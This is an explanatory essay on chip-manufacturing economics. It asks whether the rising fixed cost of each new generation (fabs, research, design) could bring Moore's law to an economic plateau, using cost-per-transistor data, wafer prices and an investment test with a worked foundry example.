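# Could the rising cost of each doubling of computing power bring hardware progress to a lasting halt?

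## Chip generations and the claim that the next one might not pay

Computers have been getting cheaper and faster for sixty years, mainly because manufacturers have kept making transistors smaller. A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip is a small piece of silicon that carries many of them in one circuit. In 1965 the most complex chips carried about 64 components. Fifty years later a manufacturer could economically put more than ten billion transistors on one. Engineers call the regular doubling behind that growth Moore's law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who described it in 1965.

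Each round of shrinking has also needed more research and more expensive machines and factories than the one before. Some engineers and forecasters have concluded that a round will eventually cost more than it would earn, so nobody will pay for it and progress will stop before it reaches the limits set by physics. This argument appears in speeches to the chip industry, engineering journals, and forecasts of when computers might match the human brain.

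### How manufacturers print a chip

Making a chip is similar to printing. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *The End of Moore's Law*, a machine projects patterns of light onto a wafer, a thin slice of silicon, while gases in the chamber deposit material on the surface or etch it away. After many patterns, the wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, which the manufacturer cuts apart and packages. Some copies fail because an impurity or a slight misalignment can ruin a circuit, and the share that works is called the yield.

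A chip factory is called a fab. Many companies that sell chips don't own one. They design their chips and pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make them.

A process generation, or node, is a step in chip manufacturing technology that packs more transistors into a given area than the step before. The leading edge is the most advanced node in volume production. In the 1980s the industry named nodes after the memory chips of the day, and in the early 1990s it began naming them after their shrinking feature sizes. Current names such as 3 nm, 2 nm or A14 no longer correspond to any physical length.

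Shrinking components is worth a lot of trouble because chips are flat, so a manufacturer can fit twice as many components into the same area by reducing each side of a component to only 71% of its former length. Brooks calculates that over 25 doublings, the equipment must become about 5,800 times finer, while a chip of the same size comes to hold more than 33 million times as many components.

Byte's *The Limits of Computing* (1998) compared a chip to a magazine page. Printing twice as many words in smaller type costs about the same in paper and ink, but the publisher has to pay the writers for the extra words. Similarly, a wafer with twice the transistors may cost little more to process, but the design and equipment cost a good deal more. Research, tools, fab and chip design make up the fixed cost of a generation, which the industry must pay before it sells the first chip.

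According to figures quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law*, labour made up less than 10% of costs in the newer American fabs of the early 2000s, and Intel's Pentium 4, a processor with 42 million transistors, took hundreds of engineers five years to develop. Once a company has paid for the fab and the design, each extra chip costs little to make, so recovering the investment depends on how many chips it sells. Kressel, writing for the OECD, observed that the most advanced chips make economic sense only in products that sell in high volumes, such as smartphones or large cloud computing systems.

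### Moore's cost curve

Moore was running research at Fairchild Semiconductor when a trade magazine asked him to forecast the next ten years of his industry. Many customers still wanted to buy single transistors and build their own circuits. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) set out to show them that putting many components on one chip would be cheaper.

One of his graphs plots the cost per component against the number of components on the chip. The curve is U-shaped, so the cost per component is lowest at an intermediate number. On the left, extra components add almost nothing to the total cost because they fit on the same piece of silicon in the same package, so the cost of each falls nearly in proportion as their number grows. On the right, falling yield pushes the cost back up. A circuit with more components has more places where a single flaw can ruin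 it, so the manufacturer discards more circuits and must recover their cost from the ones that work.

A simple model, which is not Moore's own, gives the same shape. Let K be the cost of processing and packaging one circuit, n the number of components on it, and d the average number of fatal flaws per component. If flaws land at random, a share e^(−dn) of the circuits works, and each working component costs

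K / (n × e^(−dn)).

This cost is lowest at n = 1/d. If K is $10 and there is one fatal flaw for every 50 components, a component costs $1.22 on a 10-component chip, 54 cents on a 50-component chip, 74 cents at 100 and $2.73 at 200. If engineers reduce the flaws to one per 1,000 components, by using a cleaner process or by making each component smaller so that a flaw is less likely to hit it, the cost per component is lowest at 1,000 components.

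Moore expected this movement. He estimated that cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965, and forecast that this number would rise to about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He expected each component in 1970 to cost a tenth as much as in 1965, so a chip with twenty times the components would cost only about twice as much. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, placed the minimum for 1962 at about ten components.

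In Moore's original law, the number that doubled every year was the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, not the largest number anyone could manage in a laboratory. The evidence was thin. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points, the first of which was a single transistor. Moore trusted actual products as a guide to the cheapest number because costs rise steeply beyond it, so the most complex chip on sale could not be far past it. The forecast still did well. By 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, within a factor of two of the forecast. That year Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years because he thought engineers had almost no wasted space left to remove between components.

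Moore also addressed the fixed cost in his 1965 article. His forecast for 1970 assumed that makers could produce such circuits "in moderate quantities", and under the heading "Day of reckoning" he asked when anyone should build them at all. He suggested spreading the engineering cost over several identical chips, or automating design to keep the engineering cost of any one chip low.

### Three meanings of "the cost of a doubling"

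People who complain that doublings are getting more expensive often mean the fixed cost of the next chip generation. A large part of that is the cost of a leading-edge fab, which doubles about every four years according to Rock's law.

They may also mean the cost of buying twice as much of today's hardware. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for $94 million. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) concluded from this that even massive extra funding would add only modestly to computing power in the short term. Each doubling bought this way doubles the total cost, so ten doublings beyond the $94 million machine would have cost about $96 billion at 1997 prices.

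The third meaning is the cost of a unit of computing, the inverse of price-performance. Bostrom thought Moore's law should be about exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, however engineers achieve it. This is the cost that matters to computer users, and it has fallen enormously while the fixed cost rose. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack estimated in 2015 that the tools for printing chips cost 100 times as much as they had 35 years earlier but worked 100 times as fast.

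Transistors kept getting cheaper even when that balance began to slip. By Mack's figures, the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon rose by about 10% a year over the decade before 2015, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year. Each transistor therefore became about 17.5% cheaper every year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). But Mack feared that this decline in cost might end in 2015.

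The fixed cost can rise while the cost per transistor falls. Suppose, for example, that a company can sell 500 million chips of either generation.

| | Old generation | New generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Fixed cost per chip sold | $20 | $30 |
| Cost of making one more chip | $50 | $50 |
| Full cost per chip | $70 | $80 |
| Transistors per chip | 10 billion | 20 billion |
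| Full cost per billion transistors | $7 | $4 |

The fixed cost goes up by half, but the cost per transistor drops by more than 40%. If the company sells at cost, a customer who wants 20 billion transistors pays $140 for two old chips or $80 for one new one.

Whether the new generation pays depends on how many chips the company sells. The $10 billion it spent on the old generation is already gone, so it can keep making old chips for $50 each, or $5 per billion transistors. The new generation beats that price at 500 million sales. At 200 million, the fixed cost comes to $75 per new chip, and a billion transistors cost $6.25. The two generations cost the same per transistor at 300 million chips. If the company expects to sell fewer than that, it does better to keep making the old chips, even though it knows how to build the new ones.

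A high fixed cost is therefore harmless as long as sales keep up with it. In a 2003 article that Branwen quotes, Ross argued that even a $100 billion fab would be economical if its transistors were cheap enough to undercut those from a $10 billion fab, provided somebody could raise the money.

### From a stall to a lasting halt

"The end of Moore's law" can refer to different events. In a slowdown, doublings continue but take longer, as they did after 1975. In a stall, no company builds the next generation for the time being. An economic plateau is a stall that lasts for decades because the next generation is physically possible but unprofitable. The University of Kiel's *Moore's Law* distinguishes a technical "brick wall" from this economic ending, in which manufacturers can make chips with smaller features but cannot sell them at the price they would have to charge.

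Byte cited aviation as a precedent. Aircraft builders went from the Wright brothers' biplane to the Flying Fortress bomber in about 40 years. The cost of carrying a passenger one mile fell for decades, then stopped falling in the 1960s. Speed peaked with Concorde and capacity with the Boeing 747, and research moved on to fuel economy, noise and comfort. A faster airliner was physically possible but would not have been profitable.

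Spelled out, the argument that chips will go the same way needs five premises:

1. The fixed cost of each new generation keeps rising.
2. What buyers will pay for a new generation cannot rise as fast for ever, so that sooner or later a generation comes up whose expected earnings fall short of its fixed cost.
3. Nobody builds that generation anyway: no manufacturer, no group of manufacturers sharing the bill, no big customer and no government.
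4. The step stays unprofitable for decades, because demand does not grow enough to pay for it and nobody finds a cheaper way to take it.
5. Computing power per dollar does not go on doubling by other routes, such as better chip design or cheaper production of existing generations.

Premises 1 to 3 imply a stall. Premise 4 is needed to conclude that the stall is an economic plateau, and premise 5 to conclude that if chip manufacturing plateaus, progress in computing would halt.

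### Who has made the argument

The first two premises come from Moore. In 1995 he told a conference of lithography engineers that rising cost now worried him most. A production tool had cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. Chipmakers had long offset such increases by improving yields and keeping machines busier, but he saw little room left for further improvement.

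The industry also could not keep growing fast enough to cover its rising costs. Semiconductor sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986. On the same trend they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025, and all of it by mid-century. Moore said he would be surprised by a share much above 1%. He forecast a slowdown in which progress would be "controlled from financial realities", by which he meant that the industry could not afford to go as fast as its engineers would like.

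By 1998, Byte reported, a growing number of commentators believed that the cost of new fabs, more than any technical obstacle, would flatten Moore's curve "into a plateau". The magazine relied on G. Dan Hutcheson, who had built the model that large chip companies used to plan their investment. He reasoned that costs climb steeply as a technology nears its limit, so prices exceed what buyers will pay and the market stagnates before anyone reaches the limit. But he thought chipmakers would change their business, much as aircraft builders had, and did not expect a sudden stop.

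Bostrom made a version of this claim in a note, while estimating when hardware would match the processing power of the human brain. At the time, he wrote, a new chip took about 400 engineers, a modern factory cost over $2 billion, and the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research. These figures had grown over the years, and he too was concerned with pace, pointing out that development could slow if funding "begins to level out, as it sooner or later will". He expected silicon to reach its technical limits around 2007 but saw several ways past them.

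Ten years later he gave the economic route more weight. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, needed a hardware forecast to estimate when a computer could run a detailed model of a brain. They doubted that a technical barrier would end the growth in computing power. Growth had already continued through several changes of basic technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and companies with a stake in it would spend heavily to close any gap.

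They thought it more likely that the market feedback behind the growth would weaken. Demand or expectations might fall, factories might become too expensive, development might take too long, or more efficient software might give people less reason to buy new machines. They gave no date or probability, and they did not predict a complete halt. They wrote that large sales would keep pushing prices down even without better processors, and that many customers were still to come because only about 15% of humanity owned a computer.

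Karl Rupp and Siegfried Selberherr, two engineers in Vienna, suggested in *The Economic Limit to Moore´s Law* (2010) that growth unlimited by economics might soon run out, just as cleverness had in 1975. They thought slower growth in transistor counts would also postpone the physical limit by some years. Robert Colwell, a director at the US defence research agency DARPA, said in Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law* that economics might do as much as physics to end Moore's law.

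Branwen made the claim most bluntly, in an essay mainly about how governments could slow computing by controlling chip fabs. After surveying fab prices and projecting that a single leading-edge fab might cost more than $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, Branwen suspected that nobody would spend that much "because it will be bad business". If better fabs stopped being profitable, Moore's law might end without government intervention. The essay cites simple economic models that put this end between 2015 and 2025.

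That period has passed, and companies are still building new generations. An earlier forecast also failed. In Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009), Len Jelinek, an analyst at the research firm iSuppli, predicted that at about 18 nm, tools would become too expensive to pay off through volume production. Manufacturers have since moved on to generations they sell as 3 nm and 2 nm.

Costs can overtake sales later than an analyst expects, so two missed dates do not refute the argument. But they suggest that people who look at the price of the next fab tend to underestimate either how productive the new tools will be or how much customers will pay.

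Most of these writers concentrated on premises 1 and 2 and gave little support for the others. Price records can help test premise 1 by showing how fast fixed costs have risen. Premise 2 requires a harder comparison, between what a generation costs and the extra revenue it brings in, and in 2026 much of that revenue comes from buyers of AI hardware. Premise 3 can be checked against real cases in which chipmakers faced a step that did not pay and dropped it, delayed it or found someone to share the cost. A lasting halt depends most on premise 4. Defending that premise requires showing that, for decades, neither growing demand nor cheaper design and production would make the step worth taking. Premise 5 fails if engineers can keep getting much more computing per dollar out of existing chip generations.

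## Measuring what each doubling costs

No chipmaker publishes the full fixed cost of a chip generation, so analysts have to test premise 1 with partial figures: the price of a fab, the number of researchers, the cost of a transistor and the computing power a dollar buys. Fabs and research have become much more expensive, but a dollar buys more computing power than it did a few years ago. Engineers, chip buyers and chip sellers have disagreed for more than ten years about whether transistors are still getting cheaper.

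### The price of a fab

Under Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an investor who backed Intel at its founding, the price of a fab doubles every four years. At that rate, a fab would have cost about $10 billion by 2003. Philip Ross, in the 2003 article that Branwen quotes, found that the actual cost was about $2 billion, roughly the same as in the late 1990s. Chipmakers had learned to process more wafers in a plant of the same price.

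The pause had ended by 2015, when Samsung was planning a plant for about $14 billion. That was seven times Ross's figure from twelve years earlier, which is close to Rock's pace. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the analyst Ben Bajarin (2026) estimated that building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion for TSMC's N5 (5 nm) generation and $28 to $30 billion for N2 (2 nm) and its successor, A16. Going from $2 billion in 2003 to $29 billion in 2026 means a doubling about every six years, or every seven or eight after adjusting for general inflation. At Rock's pace, the cost would have reached $108 billion by 2026.

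These comparisons are loose because fabs differ in size, so it is better to compare the cost of a fixed amount of capacity. Handel Jones (2012), who runs the market research firm International Business Strategies (IBS), put it at $1 billion for 10,000 wafers a month. Bajarin's figures work out at $3.2 billion for the same capacity at N5 and nearly $6 billion at N2. By these estimates, the cost has doubled about every five and a half years since 2012. Bajarin attributes part of the latest rise to machines that chipmakers can no longer reuse. At the last major transition, they reused 60 to 70% of their equipment. The newest generations wrap each transistor's control electrode all the way around the channel and move the power wiring to the back of the chip, and much of the old equipment can't do either job.

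Location also affects costs, but the cost of a fab is a poor guide to the price of its chips. TSMC's finance chief has said that American fabs cost four to five times as much as Taiwanese ones (Sohail, 2026, *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*). Yet AMD reported a premium of only 5 to 20% for chips from TSMC's Arizona plant (TrendForce, 2025, *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%*). TSMC absorbs some of the difference and expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3%.

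The cost of a fab is an equally poor guide to the cost of a transistor. Suppose a fab makes 50,000 wafers a month and its owner spreads its cost over five years of full production, or 3 million wafers. The N5 fab adds about $5,300 to the cost of each wafer and the N2 fab about $9,700, which is 81% more. The fab cost per transistor falls by 9% if the N2 wafer carries twice as many transistors, but rises by 21% if it carries only one and a half times as many.

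Over a longer period, transistor density has risen much faster than fab cost. Fab cost per wafer has risen almost sixfold since 2012. Over about the same period, as chips went from 28 nm to 2 nm, the number of transistors per square millimetre rose about 23-fold, according to estimates by the small website Live in the Future. Fab cost per transistor therefore fell by about three quarters.

### Research effort

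Researchers have to work out how to make a new generation of chips before anyone orders the machines for it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how that research effort has grown. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by the number of researchers working on it. They took the growth rate from Moore's law, a doubling about every two years throughout the period. To count researchers, they added up the research spending of chipmakers and equipment makers. They then divided each year's total by the going wage of highly skilled workers to get an "effective number" of researchers, which removes the effect of rising pay.

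Research effort rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density grew no faster at the end of that period than at the start, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or nearly 7% a year. An 18-fold rise is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years, so the industry had to double its research effort roughly once for every five doublings of density.

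Some commentary gives a factor of 25 instead of the published 18. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* used the larger number to object to the whole approach. It argued that, because chips had doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s and were some 32 million times as dense, nobody should be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many people as going from one to two. The fact that constant exponential growth is easy to write down doesn't make it the natural standard.

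This seems a fair criticism of the phrase "harder to find". It matters less for the plateau argument, because somebody has to pay the larger research staff whichever standard an economist prefers. The more serious problem for that argument is that research effort has grown slowly, doubling only about every ten years. Spending in dollars grew faster because skilled wages also rose, but buyers' incomes rose too.

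The measure is imperfect because company research budgets include work on products and circuit design that doesn't increase transistor density. The data also end before manufacturers adopted extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which now prints the finest features, so the 18-fold rise can't be used to judge whether the last decade was worse than earlier ones.

### Cost per transistor

The next measure combines the dearer wafer with what the chipmaker gets out of it. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes it as an identity:

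cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor.

Until 1995, a new generation of chip technology arrived about every three years and halved the area of a transistor. As long as the processing cost per unit area stayed about the same, the cost per transistor halved every three years, or fell 21% a year. In the mid-1990s the industry moved to a two-year cycle, which by the same arithmetic gives a fall of almost 30% a year.

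Processing a given area of silicon became more expensive with each generation, but every so often the industry switched to larger wafers, which brought the cost back down because each pass through a machine treated more silicon. The last such switch, to 300 mm wafers, came around 2002. Intel expected 450 mm wafers at its 22 nm generation in about 2012, but they never arrived. From then on, the cost per transistor could fall only by fitting more transistors into each area.

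Intel disclosed its own version of the identity to investors in 2015, with the 130 nm generation set to 1 to hide the dollar amounts. Flamm read these values off the graph:

| Generation | First Intel product | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
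| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Silicon became two and a half times as expensive to process, but the cost per transistor still fell by almost 90%. Flamm doubted the numbers. Area per transistor shrank by exactly 38% at each of five successive steps, which looks more like a trend line than measurements from real products. The figures also probably leave out research costs.

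How fast costs fall also depends on how long each generation takes. The step from 22 to 14 nm cut cost per transistor by 39% over two years, or 22% a year. When Flamm wrote, Intel expected its next generation to take about four years, and the same reduction over that period would be only 12% a year.

### The dispute over 28 nm

Many of Intel's competitors and their customers gave a different account. In a post called *28 nm – The Last Node of Moore's Law*, Zvi Or-Bach (2014) argued that engineers could keep making transistors smaller but no longer cheaper, because lithography was raising wafer prices and much of a chip did not shrink as much as its logic circuits. He cited figures that put on-chip memory at more than 65% of the area of an average system-on-chip, a chip that holds most of a device's electronics. Between 28 nm and 16/14 nm, this memory became only about 1.1 times as dense,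 while logic could become 4 times as dense. Another 10% or more of the area went to connections and analog circuits, which hardly shrink.

On a 100-square-millimetre chip with those shares, the memory shrinks from 65 square millimetres to 59, the logic shrinks from 25 to about 6, and the connections and analog parts stay at 10. The new chip takes up about 75 square millimetres, compared with 25 if every part had become four times denser. If the wafer price rises by more than a third, the new chip costs more than the old one.

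Or-Bach heads MonolithIC 3D, a company that develops ways to stack circuits, and his post ended by recommending that the industry stay at 28 nm and stack. Flamm lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom among the chip designers who also complained in public that their costs had stopped falling or nearly so. All of them bought wafers from foundries and had a reason to complain about the price. In 2015 a marketing director at Samsung's foundry business conceded that cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nm, which is harder to dismiss because he was selling the product. The chip-industry website SemiWiki cited an old rule of thumb that a new generation doubled the transistors on a wafer for 15% more money. It expected that probably only 28 nm chips made on larger wafers, or in a fab that had already paid for itself, would ever beat the existing 28 nm chips on cost.

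William Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing, argued the opposite in *Moore's Law: A Path Going Forward* (2016), a paper for an engineering conference. He agreed that wafer costs were rising faster than before. But he said Intel had offset this with larger gains in density than usual, helped by three-dimensional transistors and by printing fine patterns in several passes, which kept cost per transistor on its historical path. Intel was promoting its manufacturing lead to investors at the time, so Holt had an incentive to be optimistic.

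Both sides could be right about their own costs. Flamm compared two charts from those years, one of transistor costs at the foundry GlobalFoundries and one of cost per logic gate, which rose below 28 nm. The foundry's chart covered the cost of processing wafers. The other probably included the customer's spending on chip design and on masks, the stencils for printing the chip. One estimate Flamm cites puts the cost of designing an advanced chip at $170 million at 32/28 nm and $270 million at 16/14 nm. For a company that sells 200 million chips, that is 85 cents a chip for the older design and $1.35 for the newer one. At 5 million chips, it is $34 or $54, enough to cancel the saving from cheaper transistors.

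Google's Milind Shah revived the argument at a conference in 2023, when he said that transistor cost had stayed flat since 28 nm. Or-Bach took this as confirmation, but in the same article he wrote that memory cells stopped shrinking at 5 nm, several generations after the one he had called the last. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reported that the cost of 100 million gates on Google's chart had risen since 2012.

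PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questioned Google's claim by looking at Nvidia's GK104, a 28 nm graphics chip from 2012 with about 3.5 billion transistors on 294 square millimetres. Nvidia's AD104, a 5 nm-class chip that went on sale in early 2023, has about 36 billion transistors on almost the same area. Live in the Future estimates that a wafer cost $3,000 at 28 nm and $16,000 at 5 nm. If both designs yield the same share of working chips, the newer chip costs a little over five times as much and has ten times the transistors, so cost per transistor fell by nearly half.

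Although small by the industry's earlier standards, that is still an improvement over eleven years. Across all generations, the same website's estimates show cost per transistor falling by about 18% a year from 2004 to 2011 and by about 9% a year from 2011 to 2022. The estimates are rough because they divide reported wafer prices by advertised densities and assume that every transistor on the wafer works. Still, they are consistent with the chips on sale, and they fit Intel's account better than Google's. Most likely, savings slowed after 28 nm for makers of high-volume, logic-heavy chips and ended for companies with small volumes or designs that shrink badly.

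### From 3 nm to 2 nm

The newest step may be the first at which even the favoured chips stop getting cheaper. In October 2025 TrendForce passed on a rumour that a 3 nm wafer cost about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer would cost $30,000 or more. If the newer wafer holds 1.2 times as many transistors, the change in cost per transistor is

($30,000 / $20,000) / 1.2 = 1.25,

a rise of 25%. For the cost to stay level at that density, the 2 nm wafer would have to sell for $24,000.

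But TrendForce also reported different prices, with 3 nm wafers already selling for $25,000 to $27,000 and 2 nm wafers for about $30,000. With the same gain in density, cost per transistor then stays level or falls by up to 7%. The two accounts differ only on the price of 3 nm wafers. Foundries negotiate prices with each customer and don't publish them, so outsiders can't determine whether the move to 2 nm is the break in the cost trend that many say it is.

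Bajarin is sure that the cost per transistor is rising. In his model of a very large AI chip, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16, with a plausible range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. Live in the Future gives $1.32 for a billion transistors at 5 nm, about a quarter of his N5 figure. His figure includes the cost of defective chips, which are common when chips are very large, whereas the website's assumes a perfect wafer. Bajarin's firm sells the full model to subscribers. He is more confident in the upward trend than in the exact amounts, and says the cost fell or at least stayed flat through N3E, a version of TSMC's 3 nm process.

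An increase in cost at one generation would matter a great deal to the plateau argument, because lower cost would no longer be a reason to buy the new chips. They would have to be better in some other way, such as by using less power.

### What a dollar buys in AI chips

Users buy computing rather than transistors, and the research group Epoch AI has tracked how much computing a dollar buys in AI chips. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, it divided the total computing power of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measured computing power as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher just by using shorter, less precise numbers.

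Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, still gives the same rate. This rate is at least as fast as the doubling every two years that Moore settled on in 1975.

The growth was uneven. From early 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year, which could have looked like a stall. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year. Three years with one such jump are weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar answer. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and does roughly 200 times the work, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing, a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years.

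Real programs fall short of the peak performance listed on the specification sheet, by an amount that depends on memory, networking and software. The prices cover the chip module but not the server around it or the cost of running it. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts an earlier Epoch AI dataset, also excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure from its figures. A user whose main expense is power could see much smaller gains than the chip prices suggest.

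Performance per dollar mixes together too many things to be a good test of the plateau argument. It can rise because transistors shrank, because designers arranged them better, or because the seller accepted less profit. A fast doubling time is therefore good evidence that computing is still getting cheaper for buyers, but weak evidence that the latest chip generation was worth building.

### Price and cost

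Profit margins already affect the Epoch AI series. Nvidia sells most of its chips to outsiders, so Epoch AI counted them at the selling price. Google and Amazon had their chips made for their own data centers, so it counted those at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys about two and a half times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Some of that difference may be due to good engineering, but the GB300's price also includes Nvidia's profit margin.

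A wafer's price equals its manufacturing cost divided by (1 − gross margin). A wafer that costs $8,000 to make sells for $20,000 at a margin of 60%. If the foundry raises its margin to 65%, the price rises to almost $22,900, and anyone who calculates cost per transistor from wafer prices will report a 14% increase, even though nothing about production has changed.

Memory prices can move far out of step with the cost of making memory. According to Flamm's figures, Korean export prices for DRAM, a computer's main memory, fell by about 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2% a year from 2011 to 2016. He reads the change as a sign that Moore's law was slowing, though he warns that trade disputes had distorted memory prices between 1985 and 1995. In 2026 AI data centers were buying memory faster than Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could make it. The three companies raised prices by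 65 to 90% in the first quarter and as much as doubled their gross margins, according to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*. By July memory prices were five times as high as a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*.

A fivefold rise in memory prices undoes more than three years of progress at the 2005–2011 pace. Engineers still know how to make memory cheaply, but the shortage made existing memory more valuable and raised the makers' profits. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, and AI chips carry a lot of memory, so its next figures may look worse for reasons unrelated to chip generations.

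TSMC's case is less clear-cut. In July 2026 the Reuters reporters Kalia and Shah relayed a Nikkei Asia report that the foundry would raise prices by 5 to 10% from the start of 2027. The stated reasons were more expensive materials and equipment and the cost of building plants abroad. But Culpium's sources inside the company said managers had seen what memory makers were charging and told sales staff early in the year to find ways to charge more. Culpium calculated that an average price rise of 5% in the second half of 2026 could add two percentage points or more to TSMC's gross margin for the year. Price rises that only covered higher costs would not increase the margin. TSMC's official response was that its pricing is "strategic, not opportunistic".

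Both accounts can be partly true, but the list of affected products favours Culpium's. The increases extend to 12, 16 and 28 nm, where TSMC solved the engineering problems long ago and has had years to pay off the machines. TechSpot reported that orders above a customer's forecast might cost a further 10 to 15%, a surcharge typical of a seller whose factories are full. By November chip designers were hearing that wafers from foundries in general would cost 10% to more than 20% extra in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). TrendForce expected the steepest rises for 8-inch wafers, a size that leading-edge manufacturers abandoned more than twenty years ago. A price series that covers 2027 will show prices rising for every generation of chip, old and new, but that will not be evidence that shrinking has become uneconomic.

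The wafer can account for a very small part of a finished chip's price. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024, measures about 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a wafer. Even at $20,000 a wafer and with half of the chips faulty, the silicon in a working H100 costs less than $700. Epoch AI puts the selling price at $26,000 to $30,000. Memory and packaging add to the manufacturing cost, but most of the price is Nvidia's margin. If wafer prices rose 50%, Nvidia could cover the increase by raising the processor's price by little more than 1%.

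### Matching the measure to the question

The combined cost of fab capacity, research and design shows how much money the next generation will need before it earns anything. These figures support premise 1, although the cost of capacity has been growing more slowly than Rock's law predicts. Bloom and colleagues' count of researchers is a better guide to whether the technical problem itself is getting harder, because it excludes the effects of wages and plant size.

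A chip designer deciding whether to move to 2 nm needs to know the cost per transistor at its own sales volume, including design, masks and faulty chips. The wafer's price is the right number to use because the designer has to pay the foundry's margin too. The foundry needs to know the processing cost without the margin, which no outsider knows precisely. Users can judge whether computing is still getting cheaper from price-performance, averaged over several years so that a single product launch or shortage does not dominate. This is also the measure to use for premise 5.

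None of these measures can establish premise 2. A 2 nm transistor may cost 25% more than a 3 nm one and still be worth buying for a customer whose data center is short of electricity. Bajarin observes that the largest AI buyers now judge hardware by its output per watt and by the revenue a cluster of machines can bring in.

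## Working out whether the next generation pays

A company considering a new chip generation has to compare building it with continuing to make the current one. According to Premise 2, building the new generation will at some point stop being worth the extra cost. The price of a fab is not enough to work out when, because the answer also depends on sales, customers, rivals and the profits the company would have made anyway.

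### The investment test

It pays to build the next generation if the extra profit, discounted to today's money, exceeds the fixed cost:

sum over all years t of (P_new − P_old) / (1 + r)^t > F

- P_new is the profit the company expects in year t if it builds, before it subtracts the fixed cost.
- P_old is the profit it expects in the same year if it stays on the current generation.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return its investors could get elsewhere at a similar risk. At 10%, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth 91 cents today, and one that arrives in five years is worth 62 cents.
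- F is the fixed cost of the generation, counting only money the company has not yet spent.

In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), the economist Richard Gilbert likewise treats the incentive to innovate as the difference between a firm's profit with the innovation and its profit without it. A new generation can be very profitable and still not justify its development cost if the old one would have earned almost as much.

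### A worked case

Suppose a foundry can introduce a new generation for $60 billion and then sell 1.2 million wafers a year for five years. For simplicity, assume it spends all the money today and collects each year's profit at the end of the year. Its margin on a wafer is the price minus the cost of processing one more wafer, mainly materials, power and labour. This margin is higher than the gross margin in company accounts because it leaves out depreciation on buildings and machines, which the $60 billion already covers.

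Without discounting, the foundry would need $60 billion / 6 million wafers = $10,000 of extra margin per wafer. At a discount rate of 10%, an extra dollar on every wafer is worth only $4.55 million today, so the foundry needs

$60 billion / 4.55 million = about $13,200 per wafer.

If it sells half as many wafers, it needs about $26,400.

These amounts come on top of what the old generation would have earned. If the foundry could have kept selling the same number of old wafers at a margin of $8,000 each, each new wafer has to earn a margin of about $21,200. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) reported a price of $30,000, which would leave $8,800 for processing each wafer. The foundry could pass the test at that price, but with little room for setbacks.

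The invented case is realistic in size. Its 1.2 million wafers a year come to 100,000 a month. TSMC's 2 nm output will reach 90,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 110,000 by mid-2027, according to suppliers' information reported by 정 (2026) in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*. By Bajarin's estimate for N2, capacity for 100,000 wafers a month costs $56 to $60 billion, so the $60 billion in the invented case may be a little low once research is included.

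### What moves the answer

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change to the worked case | Extra margin needed per wafer |
|---|---|
| None | $13,200 |
| Half the sales, fab already built at full size | $26,400 |
| Half the sales, planned from the start | $15,400 |
| Three years of sales | $20,100 |
| Seven years of sales | $10,300 |
| Discount rate of 15% | $14,900 |
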